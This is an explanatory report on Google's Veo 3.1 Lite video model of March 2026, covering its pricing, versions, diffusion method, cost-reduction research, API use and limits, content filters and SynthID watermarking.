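# Veo 3.1 Lite: Google's low-cost video generation model of March 2026

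## The release of 31 March 2026 and the Veo models before it

Veo 3.1 Lite is a Google video generation model that makes clips of four, six or eight seconds, with sound, from a written description or a still image. Google released it to software developers on 31 March 2026, at prices starting from five cents per second of generated video. Google's announcement, *Build with Veo 3.1 Lite, our most cost-effective video generation model*, presented it as a way to build "high-volume video applications".

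Developers could use the model through the paid tier of the Gemini API, which lets their programs send requests to Google's models, or through Google AI Studio, a website where they can try those models and obtain access keys. According to Android Authority's *Google introduces a new video generation model as OpenAI shutters Sora app* (2026), the model was not available in the Gemini app, Google's chatbot for the general public.

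### What Google was selling

A video model is a program trained on a large amount of existing footage to generate new footage that matches a request. In text-to-video, the request is a written description, called a prompt, which can cover the scene, the action, the camera movement and the dialogue. In image-to-video, the developer also supplies a still image, which the model uses as the opening frame and animates. For example, an online shop could supply a photograph of a shoe and ask for a clip of the shoe turning on a stand.

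Lite produced landscape (16:9) or portrait (9:16) clips at 720p (1280×720 pixels) or 1080p (1920×1080). It did not offer 4K (about 3840×2160).

When a developer uses a model through an API, their own program sends the prompt and settings to Google's computers, which make the clip, and the program then collects the file. Unlike an app subscription, this gives the developer no editing screen, and they don't get a copy of the model either. Google bills by the number of seconds produced. Viewers may never learn which company's model made the video.

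This arrangement suits software that generates clips automatically. Google's *在 Gemini API 中使用 Veo 3.1 生成视频*, the Chinese edition of its developer guide, suggests the Fast versions of Veo for services that generate advertisements automatically, tools that test advertising ideas against each other, and apps that need social media clips quickly. Lite was meant to serve similar customers at a lower price. In its Gemini API changelog, Google (2026) also gave "rapid iteration" as a purpose. Developers rarely get the clip they want from the first prompt, and each discarded attempt costs as much as the one they keep.

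Google labelled the model a preview. Google lets developers use preview models in finished products, usually for a fee, but it may limit requests more tightly and can retire the models on as little as two weeks' notice. Stable models, which Google also calls generally available, usually do not change, and Google recommends them for most finished products.

By 30 September 2026, six months after Lite's release, Google had set 22 October as the shutdown date for Lite and the other two Veo 3.1 previews on the Gemini API, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, an outside log of changes to Google's documentation. Google had given fifteen days' notice for the older, stable versions of Veo 2 and Veo 3, posting on 15 June 2026 that they would shut down on 30 June. Developers using Veo therefore had to plan for frequent replacement of both preview and stable models.

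### From Veo to Veo 3.1

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, develops the Veo models. The first appeared in May 2024. Google's *New generative media models and tools, built with and for creators* described 1080p videos that could run longer than a minute, and listed seven earlier Google research systems that Veo built on, including Imagen Video, Phenaki and Lumiere. Google limited access to selected creators from a waiting list for VideoFX, an experimental web tool, and also worked with the filmmaker Donald Glover on a film project.

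Veo 2 followed on 16 December 2024, again through VideoFX and a waiting list. Van den Oord and Roman (2024) wrote in *State-of-the-art video and image generation with Veo 2 and Imagen 3* that it handled real-world physics and human movement better, made fewer errors such as extra fingers, and could reach 4K resolution and produce clips minutes long. But the version that reached the Gemini API on 9 April 2025 made only silent clips of five to eight seconds at 720p, according to Google's developer guide. Eight seconds remained the longest clip that any Veo model on the API, including Lite, could make from scratch in one request.

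Veo 3 added sound to the Veo models on 20 May 2025. *Fuel your creativity with new generative media models and tools* (Collins, 2025) gives street traffic, birdsong and dialogue between characters as examples of what it could generate. The model was first available to American subscribers to Google's Ultra plan, through the Gemini app and Flow, a filmmaking tool that Google launched the same day. Business customers could use it on Google Cloud's Vertex AI, which Google renamed Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in 2026.

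Google did not offer Veo 3 through the Gemini API until 17 July 2025, when it released a preview. Two weeks later it added image-to-video and a second version, Veo 3 Fast. On 9 September it made both versions generally available and lowered their prices.

Google released Veo 3.1 and Veo 3.1 Fast on 15 October 2025, at the same price as Veo 3. *Introducing Veo 3.1 and new creative capabilities in the Gemini API* (Fortin, Cobo and Vernade, 2025) described better sound and new ways to control the video. Developers could supply up to three reference images to keep a character or product looking the same from one shot to the next. They could also set the first and last frames and have the model generate the movement between them. Because clips were short, scene extension let developers continue an existing Veo clip from its final second, and they could repeat this to build a video of a minute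 or more.

The last update before Lite came on 13 January 2026. In *Veo 3.1 Ingredients to Video*, Wong (2026) announced improvements to video made from reference images and support for the vertical format of phone screens. Google added 4K output the same day. According to PetaPixel's *Google Veo 3.1 Updates Promise Even More Realistic AI-Generated Video* (2026), the model itself still generated video at up to 1080p, and a separate upscaling step enlarged the picture to 4K.

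Over these two years, Google gave developers access to new Veo models progressively sooner. They waited nearly four months after the announcement of Veo 2 to use it through the Gemini API and about eight weeks for Veo 3, but had Veo 3.1 on the first day. By March 2026 Google had also built Veo into YouTube Shorts, Google Photos and its other consumer products, but at launch it offered Lite only to developers. Lite was also unusual because Google announced a lower price but no features that Veo 3.1 Fast lacked.

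### Standard, Fast and Lite

Until 31 March, developers on the Gemini API chose between Veo 3.1 Fast and a more expensive version that Google calls Veo 3.1. This report calls the latter "Standard" to distinguish it from the whole family. On 31 March Google added Lite below Fast, as Li reported that day in *Google commits to video generation, announces Veo 3.1 Lite*. Two days later Google released Lite on Vertex AI, again as a preview. The other two versions had been generally available there since November, according to Google Cloud's *Veo 3.1*.

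| | Veo 3.1 Standard | Veo 3.1 Fast | Veo 3.1 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the Gemini API from | 15 October 2025 | 15 October 2025 | 31 March 2026 |
| Largest picture | 4K | 4K | 1080p |
| Extends earlier Veo clips | Yes | Yes | No |
| On Vertex AI | Generally available from 17 November 2025 | Generally available from 17 November 2025 | Preview from 2 April 2026 |

Standard and Fast accept the same kinds of request, so a developer choosing between them weighs price and speed against quality. Lite, however, supports neither 4K nor extension, according to *Veo 3.1 Lite preview* (2026), the model's page in Google's developer documentation. The lack of 4K matters little for clips watched on a phone, but the lack of extension is more serious for continuous scenes, because developers have to join separate clips with other software to make a longer video.

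Google did not specify at launch how the three versions differed in quality, according to The Decoder's *Google's Veo 3.1 Lite cuts video generation costs by more than half*. A partial answer came on 8 April in Google DeepMind's model card, a short fact sheet that the laboratory publishes for each model. The card, *Veo 3.1 Lite* (2026), compares Lite with Fast on the two tasks that Lite offers. Lite had a win rate of 54.6% in text-to-video (1,000 prompts) and 47.2% in image-to-video (646 prompts).

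Those figures are surprisingly good for the cheaper model. If each prompt produced one independent verdict, chance could move the text-to-video score by about three percentage points either way and the image-to-video score by about four. On that assumption, Lite was slightly ahead of Fast from text, and the two were too close to separate from an image. However, Google ran the test itself, and the card gives only one overall score for each task, so buyers cannot tell whether Lite did better on picture, movement or sound. The card also leaves out a comparison with Standard, which would be the most likely to show a loss of quality.

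The two main claims in the launch announcement also compared Lite with Fast. Google promised the same speed at "less than 50% of the cost of Veo 3.1 Fast". Whether the cost claim holds depends on the resolution and the date, as the price list below shows. The speed claim is difficult to check from Google's material, because the announcement contains no timings and the developer guide gives only one range for all the Veo models, from 11 seconds per request to six minutes at busy times.

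In the same post, Google announced a price cut for Fast from 7 April, which would narrow the advertised price gap between Fast and Lite. The timing of the release also drew attention because OpenAI had said a week earlier that it would close Sora, its video generator. Li presented Lite as a sign of Google's commitment to video and quoted people at Google who had posted that "video's here to stay". Google did not mention OpenAI in the announcement, and ended it by telling developers to expect more updates soon.

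## How the model makes video with sound, and what makes it cheaper

Veo 3.1 Lite generates video by latent diffusion. A neural network starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a compressed version of the clip remains. Other networks then decode this into pictures and sound. Google has published a general account of the method for Veo 3, but very little about Lite itself. Google DeepMind describes Lite in its model card as "based on Veo 3" and refers readers to Veo 3's card for the architecture, training data, hardware and software.

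Google has not explained why it can charge less for Lite than for Fast. However, researchers have measured what makes open video models expensive to run and tested several ways to make them cheaper.

### From a prompt to a finished clip

Google's *Veo*, a technical report on Veo 3, describes a system that combines a denoising network with two autoencoders, one for video and one for audio. Each autoencoder consists of an encoder network, which compresses data into a smaller set of numbers called latents, and a decoder network, which approximately reconstructs the original data from them.

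Compression matters because raw video is large. An eight-second clip at 720p and 24 frames per second has 192 frames, which contain about 531 million colour values. Google does not give Veo's compression rate, but the rate is public for Wan2.1, an open model from Alibaba. *Video Killed the Energy Budget* (Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni, 2025) treats Wan2.1 as representative of modern text-to-video systems. Wan2.1's autoencoder would reduce the same clip to about 11 million numbers.

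A text encoder first turns the prompt into numbers that the denoising network can use. Google does not describe Veo's text encoder; Wan2.1 uses T5, an existing language model. Google also does not explain how the opening image enters the network in image-to-video. *Ovi* (2025), a paper on an open model for video with sound, describes a method common in open models, which keeps the image fixed as the first frame while generating the others.

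The program then fills the clip's latents with Gaussian noise, which is random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The denoising network takes these numbers and the encoded prompt and estimates how much of each number is noise. The program removes part of the estimated noise and runs the network again on the result. Early steps settle the broad layout of the scene, and later steps add detail. Because the starting noise differs each time, the same prompt can produce different clips.

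Veo removes noise from the video and audio latents together. Sharma, Navuluru and colleagues (2026), in *Joint and Cross-Modal Video-Audio Generation and Editing*, explain why this helps to synchronize sound and picture. A prompt for a slamming door does not specify when the door slams, so a system that generated picture and sound separately could put the bang half a second before or after the door closes. A network that processes both can match the bang to the frame in which the door closes.

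Some models generate picture and sound with a single network, while others use two networks that exchange information during generation. Designers also have to align the timing of the two streams, because audio has far more samples per second than video has frames. Google describes Veo's denoiser only as "transformer-based" and does not explain how it connects the two streams.

Once the last step is complete, the decoders turn the video latents into frames and the audio latents into a soundtrack.

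### How the network learns to remove noise

To train the denoising network, engineers add a known amount of noise to a real example and have the network predict that noise. They adjust the network to reduce its error, then repeat this for many examples and noise levels. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, the paper to which Google's report links, wrote the basic objective as follows:

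$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\left[\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\!\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\;t\right)\right\|^2\right]$$

- $x_0$ is the clean training example. In Veo, this is a clip's compressed video and audio.
- $\epsilon$ is the random noise that the engineers add.
- $t$ is the step number. A higher number means more noise.
- $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the example survives at step $t$. Near 1, the example is almost clean, and near 0 it is almost pure noise.
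- $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise, and $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- $\|\cdot\|^2$ adds up the squared differences between the true noise and the estimate.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over randomly chosen examples, noise and steps.
- $L(\theta)$ is the resulting average error, which training makes as small as possible.

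The expression inside the round brackets is the noisy mixture the network receives. A text-to-video model also receives a caption of the clip, so it learns which footage goes with which words.

Ho and colleagues generated still images in 1,000 steps, running the network once per step. Later models need far fewer steps. *Ovi* says that most recent models for video with sound use a variant called flow matching, in which the network typically predicts a direction of change from noise towards the finished clip. Google does not say which variant Veo uses.

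Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) lists audio, video and images as the training data. Google used several of its Gemini models to write captions at different levels of detail, since most footage lacks a full description. It removed unsafe captions and personal information, and filtered the videos for quality and compliance. It also removed near-duplicates, which reduces the risk that the model will copy a particular clip. Google does not say where the footage came from or how much it used.

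Google trained Veo 3 with the JAX and ML Pathways software on its own Tensor Processing Units, chips for the large calculations that neural networks require. It does not state the number of chips or the training time. In the model card, Google acknowledges that Veo 3 had difficulty keeping complex scenes and movements consistent. Google has published no separate figures for Lite.

### What drives the cost

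The denoising network accounts for most of the computing in a model such as Wan2.1 because it runs at every step, while the text encoder and the video decoder run once per clip. Delavande and colleagues measured the smaller version of Wan2.1 on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, and found that generation time rose in proportion to the number of steps, so halving the steps roughly halves the computing.

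Many models also run the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it. The program then exaggerates the difference between the two results, which makes the clip follow the prompt more closely. This technique, classifier-free guidance, roughly doubles the computation.

A larger network does more computation each time it runs. The two versions of Wan2.1 have 1.3 billion and 14 billion parameters. At the same settings (50 steps and 81 frames at 720p), the smaller version took 410 seconds and the larger one took 1,875 seconds, about 4.6 times as long with nearly eleven times the parameters.

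Picture size and clip length have a steeper effect because of a calculation called attention. The network divides the latents into elements, each covering a small patch of the picture over a few frames. In full attention, the network compares every element with every other. This helps it keep a shoe the same colour throughout the clip, but doubling the number of elements quadruples the number of comparisons.

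Delavande and colleagues give the number of elements for Wan2.1 as $(1+T/4)\times(H/16)\times(W/16)$, where $T$ is the number of frames and $H$ and $W$ are the height and width in pixels. The table shows the results of this formula for the clip sizes Lite offers.

| Clip at 24 frames per second | Frames | Elements | Comparisons, relative to 8 seconds at 720p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds, 720p | 96 | 90,000 | 0.26 |
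| 8 seconds, 720p | 192 | 176,400 | 1 |
| 8 seconds, 1080p | 192 | 396,900 | 5.06 |

A 1080p frame has 2.25 times the pixels of a 720p frame, so full attention takes about five times (2.25 squared) as much computation. Veo's element counts may be quite different, but this ratio would be the same for any model that applied full attention at both sizes with the same compression. Some of the network's other work grows only in proportion to the number of elements. When that work is included, the researchers' formula for the smaller Wan2.1 shows each step taking about 4.8 times as much computation at 1080p.

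In tests at sizes from 256×256 to 3520×1980 pixels, the measured times followed the predicted curve, with an average error of 14%. The researchers tested clips of only up to 100 frames, which is shorter than an eight-second Veo clip. They also did not measure sound generation, which Wan2.1 does not support.

### Why 1080p costs only 1.6 times as much

Google charges 1.6 times as much per second for Lite at 1080p as at 720p, far less than the fivefold increase in comparisons.

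One possible reason is upscaling. Lite could generate every clip at 720p or below and then enlarge the picture with a network that needs less compute. When Google improved 1080p output for Veo 3.1 in January 2026, Wong attributed the improvement to "state-of-the-art upscaling", and Fortin (2026), in *Enhanced Veo 3.1 capabilities are now available in the Gemini API*, referred to "enhancement techniques". But both posts are older than Lite, and the English edition of Google's developer guide, *Generate videos with Veo 3.1 in Gemini API*, says Veo 3.1 can "directly generate" video at 720p, 1080p or 4K.

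Lite could also use a form of attention that skips most comparisons. At best, this would bring the increase down to about 2.25 times, in line with the number of pixels. For this method alone to bring it down to 1.6 times, about half the cost of a 720p clip would have to come from work that does not depend on picture size.

The ratio may also be just a pricing decision. According to The Decoder's price table, Google charged the same for Veo 3.1 Standard at 720p and 1080p, although Google warns in its guide that higher resolutions take longer. Google also bills by the second, so eight seconds of Lite video cost twice as much as four, even though the longer clip would need nearly four times as many comparisons with full attention. Google's prices are therefore a poor indicator of its computing costs, and the 1.6 ratio does not prove any of these explanations.

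### Ways to make a video model cheaper

Researchers have concentrated on reducing the number of steps. In distillation, they train one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, which requires more computation. The student can learn to do in one step what takes the teacher several. *DisCa* (2026) tested this on HunyuanVideo, an open model that normally uses 50 steps and runs the network twice per step. The scores come from VBench, a set of automatic tests for generated video.

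| Version of HunyuanVideo | Steps | Seconds per clip | Overall score | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, two runs per step | 50 | 1,155 | 79.9% | 73.5% |
| Distilled to one run per step | 50 | 581 | 77.9% | 66.7% |
| Distilled to fewer steps | 20 | 232 | 79.5% | 70.4% |
| Distilled to fewer steps | 10 | 119 | 78.7% | 68.2% |

The ten-step version was nearly ten times as fast as the original and scored only 1.2 points lower overall, but more than five points lower on matching the prompt. Results also depended on the training method. With MeanFlow, the method that *DisCa* modified, a ten-step model was just as fast but scored only 60.9% on matching the prompt.

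In a user study in *Adaptive Video Distillation* (2026), viewers preferred a distilled model to its more expensive teacher, Wan2.1. Lite's good results against Fast in Google's own comparison are therefore consistent with distillation, but also with other methods.

A developer can also use a smaller network, either by training one from scratch or by pruning a large one, which means removing parts of it. The two sizes of Wan2.1 show how much time a smaller network can save, but Delavande and colleagues did not compare the quality of the two models' clips. Developers can combine pruning with distillation. *Dynamic-in-Few-Step* (2026) describes a way to prune a video model and reduce it to four steps in the same training process, with the 50-step Wan model as the teacher.

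Stronger compression leaves the network with fewer elements to compare. The autoencoder in *FSVideo* (2026) turns each block of 64×64 pixels over four frames into a single position in the latents. One element in Wan2.1 covers only 16×16 pixels, so a network that treated each *FSVideo* position as one element would have about a sixteenth as many. However, the decoder may fail to restore fine detail. According to *FSVideo*, earlier autoencoders with strong compression may produce poor video, but the paper reports competitive results for its own, which stores more numbers at each position.

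Sparse attention keeps the elements but skips the comparisons between them that are likely to matter least. In one test on Wan2.1, *SpargeAttention2* (2026) cut attention time from 2,550 seconds to 157, a speed-up of about 16 times. Total generation time fell from 3,043 seconds to 650, a speed-up of only 4.7 times, because the other 493 seconds of work did not change. In a second test, with much shorter running times, the overall speed-up was 2.3 times. The paper reports quality close to that of full attention in both tests.

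Other results for sparse attention are more modest. *PARK* (2026) made four open models between 1.53 and 1.76 times as fast from start to finish, also with scores close to full attention. *Veda* (2026) reports speed-ups of up to 4.03 times on one model and 2.64 times on another at 720p, but these figures are for a single layer, so they can't be compared directly with times for a whole clip.

These methods can work together. *TurboDiffusion* (2025) combined fewer steps and sparse attention with less precise arithmetic, which lets a chip do more calculations in the same time. It reports that denoising became 100 to 200 times as fast on several Wan models, with "negligible quality degradation". A clip then took less than a minute on one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card.

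### What could explain Lite's lower price

In spring 2026, Fast cost 1.5 to 3 times as much as Lite, depending on the resolution and the date. Several of the methods above have produced larger savings on open models, but most of those experiments began with slow models that had few such optimisations. Google may already have used some of these methods in Fast, which would leave less to gain in Lite.

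Google says Lite runs at the same speed as Fast. This weakly suggests that Lite needs about as much computing, since less computing normally means a shorter wait on the same chips. If so, Google may be accepting a lower profit on Lite. But Lite may still need less computing. Google could run it on fewer or cheaper chips, or make more clips at once on each chip, and so save money without shortening the wait.

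Google has not disclosed Lite's parameter count, number of denoising steps, compression rate or type of attention. It also has not confirmed whether it distilled Lite from another model. Google calls Lite "high-efficiency" on the model's documentation page and writes that it "leverages" Veo 3.1, but traces it to Veo 3 in the model card. Both descriptions would fit a model distilled from Veo 3.1, a smaller network with the same design, or an existing Veo network that runs for fewer steps.

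## What a developer can request and what comes back

A developer's program requested a clip from Lite through the Gemini API by sending a model name, a prompt and a few settings. Google planned to shut down the Gemini API version on 22 October 2026, but the Vertex AI version, which Google Cloud still listed in December, works in much the same way.

### Sending the request

The program sent an access key from Google AI Studio and the model name, `veo-3.1-lite-generate-preview`. The exact name mattered because Google uses a different one on Vertex AI, `veo-3.1-lite-generate-001`. According to *Veo 3.1 Reference Images*, a post on Google's developer forum, the Gemini API returned a "not found" error when a request used the Vertex AI name for Veo 3.1 Standard.

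Google limits the prompt to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 700 words of English, far more than most eight-second scenes need. In its prompt guide, Google recommends describing the subject, action and visual style, and adding camera movement, framing and lighting where they matter. Developers also use the prompt to control the soundtrack, putting dialogue in quotation marks and describing sound effects and background noise. Google fully supports only English prompts and has not evaluated other languages.

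For image-to-video, the developer had to supply an opening frame and could add a closing one. Google Cloud's *Generate videos from an image*, which covers Standard and Fast, recommends images of at least 720p with the same aspect ratio as the video, because the service may resize or crop others. A square photograph, for example, could lose its top and bottom in a landscape video. Lite probably treats images the same way.

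Veo 3 models also accept a seed, a number that makes the output more repeatable. Google warns that the same seed does not guarantee the same clip, so it is safer to save a good clip than to rely on generating it again.

In simplified form, a program that animates a photograph of a shoe looks like this:

```
job = send_request(
    model      = "veo-3.1-lite-generate-preview",
    prompt     = "The shoe turns slowly on its stand. Soft piano music.",
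    image      = "shoe.png",      # optional opening frame
    seconds    = 8,
    resolution = "1080p",
    shape      = "9:16")

while job is not done:
    wait 10 seconds
    job = check_status(job.id)

if job contains a video:
    download(job.video, "shoe.mp4")
else:
    report_problem(job)
```

### Waiting for the clip and collecting it

Making a clip takes too long for an ordinary web request, so Google immediately returns a job identifier. The developer's program then checks the job's status at regular intervals (polling), which Google's examples do every ten seconds.

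Documented waits ranged from 11 seconds to six minutes, so an app could not promise its users a clip at a particular moment. It also needed a time limit in case a job never finished. Vercel, which gives developers access to many AI models through one interface, handles the polling for its customers. Its software checks every five seconds and by default stops checking after ten minutes, according to Vercel's *Veo 3.1 Lite Generate*.

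When the job finished, Google's reply normally contained the address of one video file with sound, which the program downloaded using the same access key. Some jobs produced no video because Google's filters had blocked it. Google deleted finished videos from its servers after two days, so an app that showed old clips had to store its own copies.

From 4 May 2026, developers could use webhooks instead of polling, which means repeatedly checking whether a job has finished. With a webhook, Google sends a message to a web address on the developer's own server when the job finishes. *Reduce friction and latency for long-running jobs with Webhooks in Gemini API* (Loher and Harrirou, 2026) presented this as a replacement for "inefficient polling". It makes little difference for one clip but more for a service with hundreds of jobs running at once, which would otherwise send thousands of status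 checks.

According to Google's *Webhooks*, developers can register one webhook address for a whole project or supply one with a single request. When a video is finished, Google sends that address a message containing the job identifier, the file name and the file's address. The developer's program still has to download the file.

The developer's server has to acknowledge each webhook message within a few seconds, or Google will keep resending it for up to 24 hours. The same message can therefore arrive twice, and a program that doesn't check for duplicates might publish the same advertisement twice. The server should also check the digital signature on each message, since anyone who discovered the server's address could send a fake message. Google lists failure messages for some other kinds of job but only a completion message for video, so a cautious developer would still poll any job that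 had produced no message after several minutes.

### Options and limits

The table shows the options that Google documented for the Gemini API in July 2026.

| Option | Veo 3.1 Lite | Veo 3.1 Standard and Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Clip length | 4, 6 or 8 seconds | 4, 6 or 8 seconds |
| Resolution | 720p or 1080p | 720p, 1080p or 4K |
| Clip length above 720p | 8 seconds only | 8 seconds only |
| Shape | Landscape or portrait | Landscape or portrait |
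| Opening image | Yes | Yes |
| Closing image | Yes, with an opening image | Yes, with an opening image |
| Reference images | No | Up to three, in 8-second clips |
| Extension of an earlier clip | No | Yes, at 720p |
| Sound | Always on | Always on |
| Frames per second | 24 | 24 |
| Clips per request | 1 | 1 |

Veo 3.1 Lite generates 1080p video only in eight-second clips. A developer who needs four seconds at 1080p has to generate and pay for eight, then cut the clip. The default resolution, 720p, allows all three lengths. Google's launch announcement lists the three lengths and two resolutions without this restriction.

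Google's guide is inconsistent about reference images, the pictures that keep a character or product looking the same. It marks them as unavailable for Lite, yet its entry on clip length requires Lite to use eight seconds "when using reference images". That requirement is probably text left over from the other versions. Apiframe, which resells access to Lite, also tells its customers that the model does not support reference images.

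Sound is always on, so a developer who wants a silent clip, or different music, has to remove the soundtrack with other software.

### Making a 30-second advertisement

To make a 30-second video at 720p, a developer could join three eight-second clips, the longest Lite can make, and one six-second clip. At 1080p, where every clip lasts eight seconds, they would need to join four clips and trim two seconds.

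Lite has no record of earlier clips when it handles a request, so two prompts that both ask for "a woman in a red coat" may produce different women in different coats. The shape of the product, the furniture and the light can also change. Longer descriptions help, but they cannot fully specify a face. With Standard or Fast, the developer could supply the same reference images for every clip.

With Lite, the best substitute is to control the opening and closing frames. The developer can use the last frame of one clip as the opening image of the next, so the two match at the join. They could also prepare five still images, perhaps with an image model, and have Lite generate the movement between each consecutive pair. The images then work as a storyboard, and any change in the product's appearance has to disappear by the next image.

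With prepared images, the program can submit all four requests at once. If each clip starts from the end of the previous one, the program has to wait for each clip before requesting the next. By Google's figures, generating all four this way takes between 44 seconds and 24 minutes, not counting any clips the developer rejects.

Movement can change abruptly between clips even when their frames match, because a still image does not show speed or direction. If the camera is moving left at the end of one clip, it may stop or move right at the start of the next. The extension feature in Standard and Fast reduces this problem because it starts from 24 frames of movement instead of a single image.

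Sound is harder to match between clips because an image contains none. A character's voice may change, and music will probably restart at each join. Google warns that even extension cannot continue a voice effectively unless the person is speaking in the final second. For an advertisement made with Lite, it would be safer to record the narration and music separately and add them to the finished video.

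These problems matter less if the advertisement consists of separate shots, because viewers expect the picture and background noise to change when a film cuts from, say, a runner's feet to a city street. Lite therefore suits a quick series of shots better than one continuous scene or a conversation.

### The Vertex AI version

Lite entered preview on Vertex AI on 2 April 2026 and was still in preview in December. Google Cloud said in June that the preview terms allowed customers to use the model in commercial products.

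The Vertex AI version offers the same clip lengths, aspect ratios and resolutions, but one request can produce up to four clips, so a developer can choose the best. According to Google Cloud's general instructions for Veo, customers can have finished videos sent to their own cloud storage, which avoids the two-day limit.

Business customers get fewer assurances with Lite than with the other versions. Google Cloud has promised not to retire Standard and Fast before 4 May 2027 but gives no such date for Lite. It also lists four security controls for each of those two versions, including customer-managed encryption keys and control over where data is stored, but none for Lite. This could rule out Lite for a bank or a hospital, despite its lower price.

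Google's documents are inconsistent about whether the Vertex AI version accepts images. Google announced image-to-video at launch, but for the Gemini API and Google AI Studio. Google's *Veo 3.1 Lite Model Card* (2026) lists images among the inputs and Vertex AI among the places where Lite is available, without distinguishing between services. Google Cloud's December specification marks image input for Lite as "Not supported", but a few lines later gives a maximum size of 20 MB for images used in image-to-video.

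Two other Google Cloud pages, the image-to-video guide and *Generate videos using first and last video frames*, support the stricter reading, since both list only the Standard and Fast model names as accepted. But companies that resell the model under its Vertex AI name offer image input. Vercel tells customers that Lite can animate an image, and GMI Cloud's *veo-3.1-lite-generate-001 API Usage Guide* describes control of the first and last frames.

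The resellers' offers suggest that image input works and that Google Cloud's specification is wrong or out of date. Google Cloud has not confirmed this, so it would be safer to send a test image before building a product that depends on the feature.

### Usage limits

According to Google's *Rate limits*, request limits apply to a whole project, so creating more access keys does not raise them. Daily limits reset at midnight Pacific time.

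The allowance depends on the customer's usage tier. Customers enter Tier 1 when they set up billing. They qualify for Tier 2 after paying Google Cloud $100 and waiting three days from their first payment, and for Tier 3 after paying $1,000 and waiting 30 days. Google may also limit spending in any ten minutes to $10, $50 or $200, depending on the tier.

Google shows each model's exact request limit only in Google AI Studio, but some customers have posted theirs. In *Tier 1 Quota AI Studio*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Henry_Winchester complained that Lite had stopped working after ten requests in a day. A reply confirmed that ten was the daily limit for Veo in Tier 1.

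Ten requests produce at most 80 seconds of video. A developer making the 30-second advertisement above could generate each of its four clips twice, with two requests left. Ten clips cost less than $7 even at 1080p, so a Tier 1 customer would reach the daily limit before the $10 spending limit. In Tier 1, the Gemini API allowed little more than testing, although Google advertised Lite for high-volume applications.

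Some customers reported that they could not use even this allowance. In *Veo 3.1 Tier 1 429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED error even with available quota*, a developer said Google rejected every Lite request even though the dashboard showed that none of the day's ten had been used. Another developer reported the same problem with both Lite and Fast for more than two days in *Veo 3.1 (lite + fast) 429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED for 48h+*. These individual complaints do not show how common the fault was. Google warns that its stated limits are not guaranteed.

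Vertex AI has a much higher stated quota of 50 requests per minute for Lite, although Google Cloud confusingly labels the unit as tokens. At four clips per request, that would allow up to 200 clips a minute. The model runs only in Google Cloud's `us-central1` region in the United States.

### Other places to use Lite

Besides the developer services, the April model card lists Flow (Google's filmmaking tool) and Google Workspace (its office applications), so people could use Lite without writing code. The card does not specify which Workspace applications include it.

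Developers can also use Lite through other companies, including Vercel, Apiframe, GMI Cloud and fal. Fal offers a version that animates between a first and a last frame. These services let developers switch between models from different companies without rewriting much of their program. They set their own request formats and time limits, and some of their documentation is unreliable. For example, Vercel lists video as an input for Lite, but Google does not support video input for the model.

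Some of these companies continued to offer Lite after the date Google had planned to shut down the Gemini API version. Scenario, a platform for generating images and video, still included it in a list updated on 18 November 2026, alongside Standard, Fast and the newer Gemini Omni models.

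## Watermarks, content filters and the risks of cheap video

Google checks both the request for a Lite clip and the finished video, and adds an invisible watermark called SynthID. Its developer guide describes these safeguards for all Veo models. Lite differs in its low price, which lets scammers and spammers make clips as cheaply as advertisers can.

### Rules and filters

Developers must first accept Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, which bans scams, sexually explicit content, hate speech, harassment and incitement to violence. The policy also bans tampering with the safety filters and impersonating a real person, living or dead, without explicit disclosure.

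Google's software checks each prompt and any uploaded image, and blocks material that breaks the rules. Google Cloud's published filter categories for Vertex AI include hate, violence, sexual content, dangerous content, child safety and third-party content. A refusal can include a numeric code for the category, so a developer can tell whether the violence filter or the celebrity filter stopped the request. The error message also includes an invitation to report mistakes.

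On the Gemini API, the rules on showing people depended on the type of request and the location, according to Google's developer guide.

| Location | Text-to-video | Image-to-video |
|---|---|---|
| EU, UK, Switzerland, Middle East and North Africa | Adults only | Adults only |
| Elsewhere | Adults and children | Adults only |

A developer in the United States could therefore generate a clip of a child opening a present from a text description, but could not animate a photograph of a child. A developer in France could do neither. Google does not give a reason for the stricter rule on images, but an uploaded photograph is more likely to show a real child.

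On Vertex AI, a customer who wants to generate videos of children needs both the right setting and Google's approval for the project. Google also requires approval for photorealistic depictions of prominent people, but its filter for such depictions does not cover private individuals. According to its help page on the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google treats using someone's image without their consent as misuse, but a filter cannot detect from a photograph whether the person in it consented.

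After generating a clip, Google runs it through further safety filters and checks for memorization, where a model reproduces its training material too closely. Google can block a clip because of its soundtrack alone. It does not charge for blocked clips. On Vertex AI, a customer who requests several clips at once may receive only the ones that passed.

### How SynthID works

SynthID consists of small changes to the picture and sound that people do not notice but Google's software can detect. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the version for images and video frames. One neural network, the encoder, adds the mark after a model has generated the image. A second, the decoder, looks for the mark without needing the original image or the prompt.

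The watermark encoder works on finished images, so Google can use it with any model. The researchers aimed to keep the extra time to less than a tenth of the generation time, so watermarking should add little to the cost of even a cheap model. By October 2025, Google had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames.

A more visible watermark would be easier to detect after someone compresses or crops the picture, but it would spoil the image. The decoder can also miss a real mark or find one that isn't there. When Gowal and colleagues compared a version of SynthID for outside partners with rival systems, they set each one to flag 0.1% of unmarked images by mistake. At that rate, checking one million unmarked images would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Google's public detectors may use a different setting.

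People can check a video in two main ways. The first is the Gemini app, which has offered video checks since 18 December 2025, according to PPC Land. A user uploads the file and asks whether Google's AI made it. The app examines picture and sound separately and shows which parts contain the watermark. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* gives limits of 100 MB and 90 seconds per video, with about ten video checks a day.

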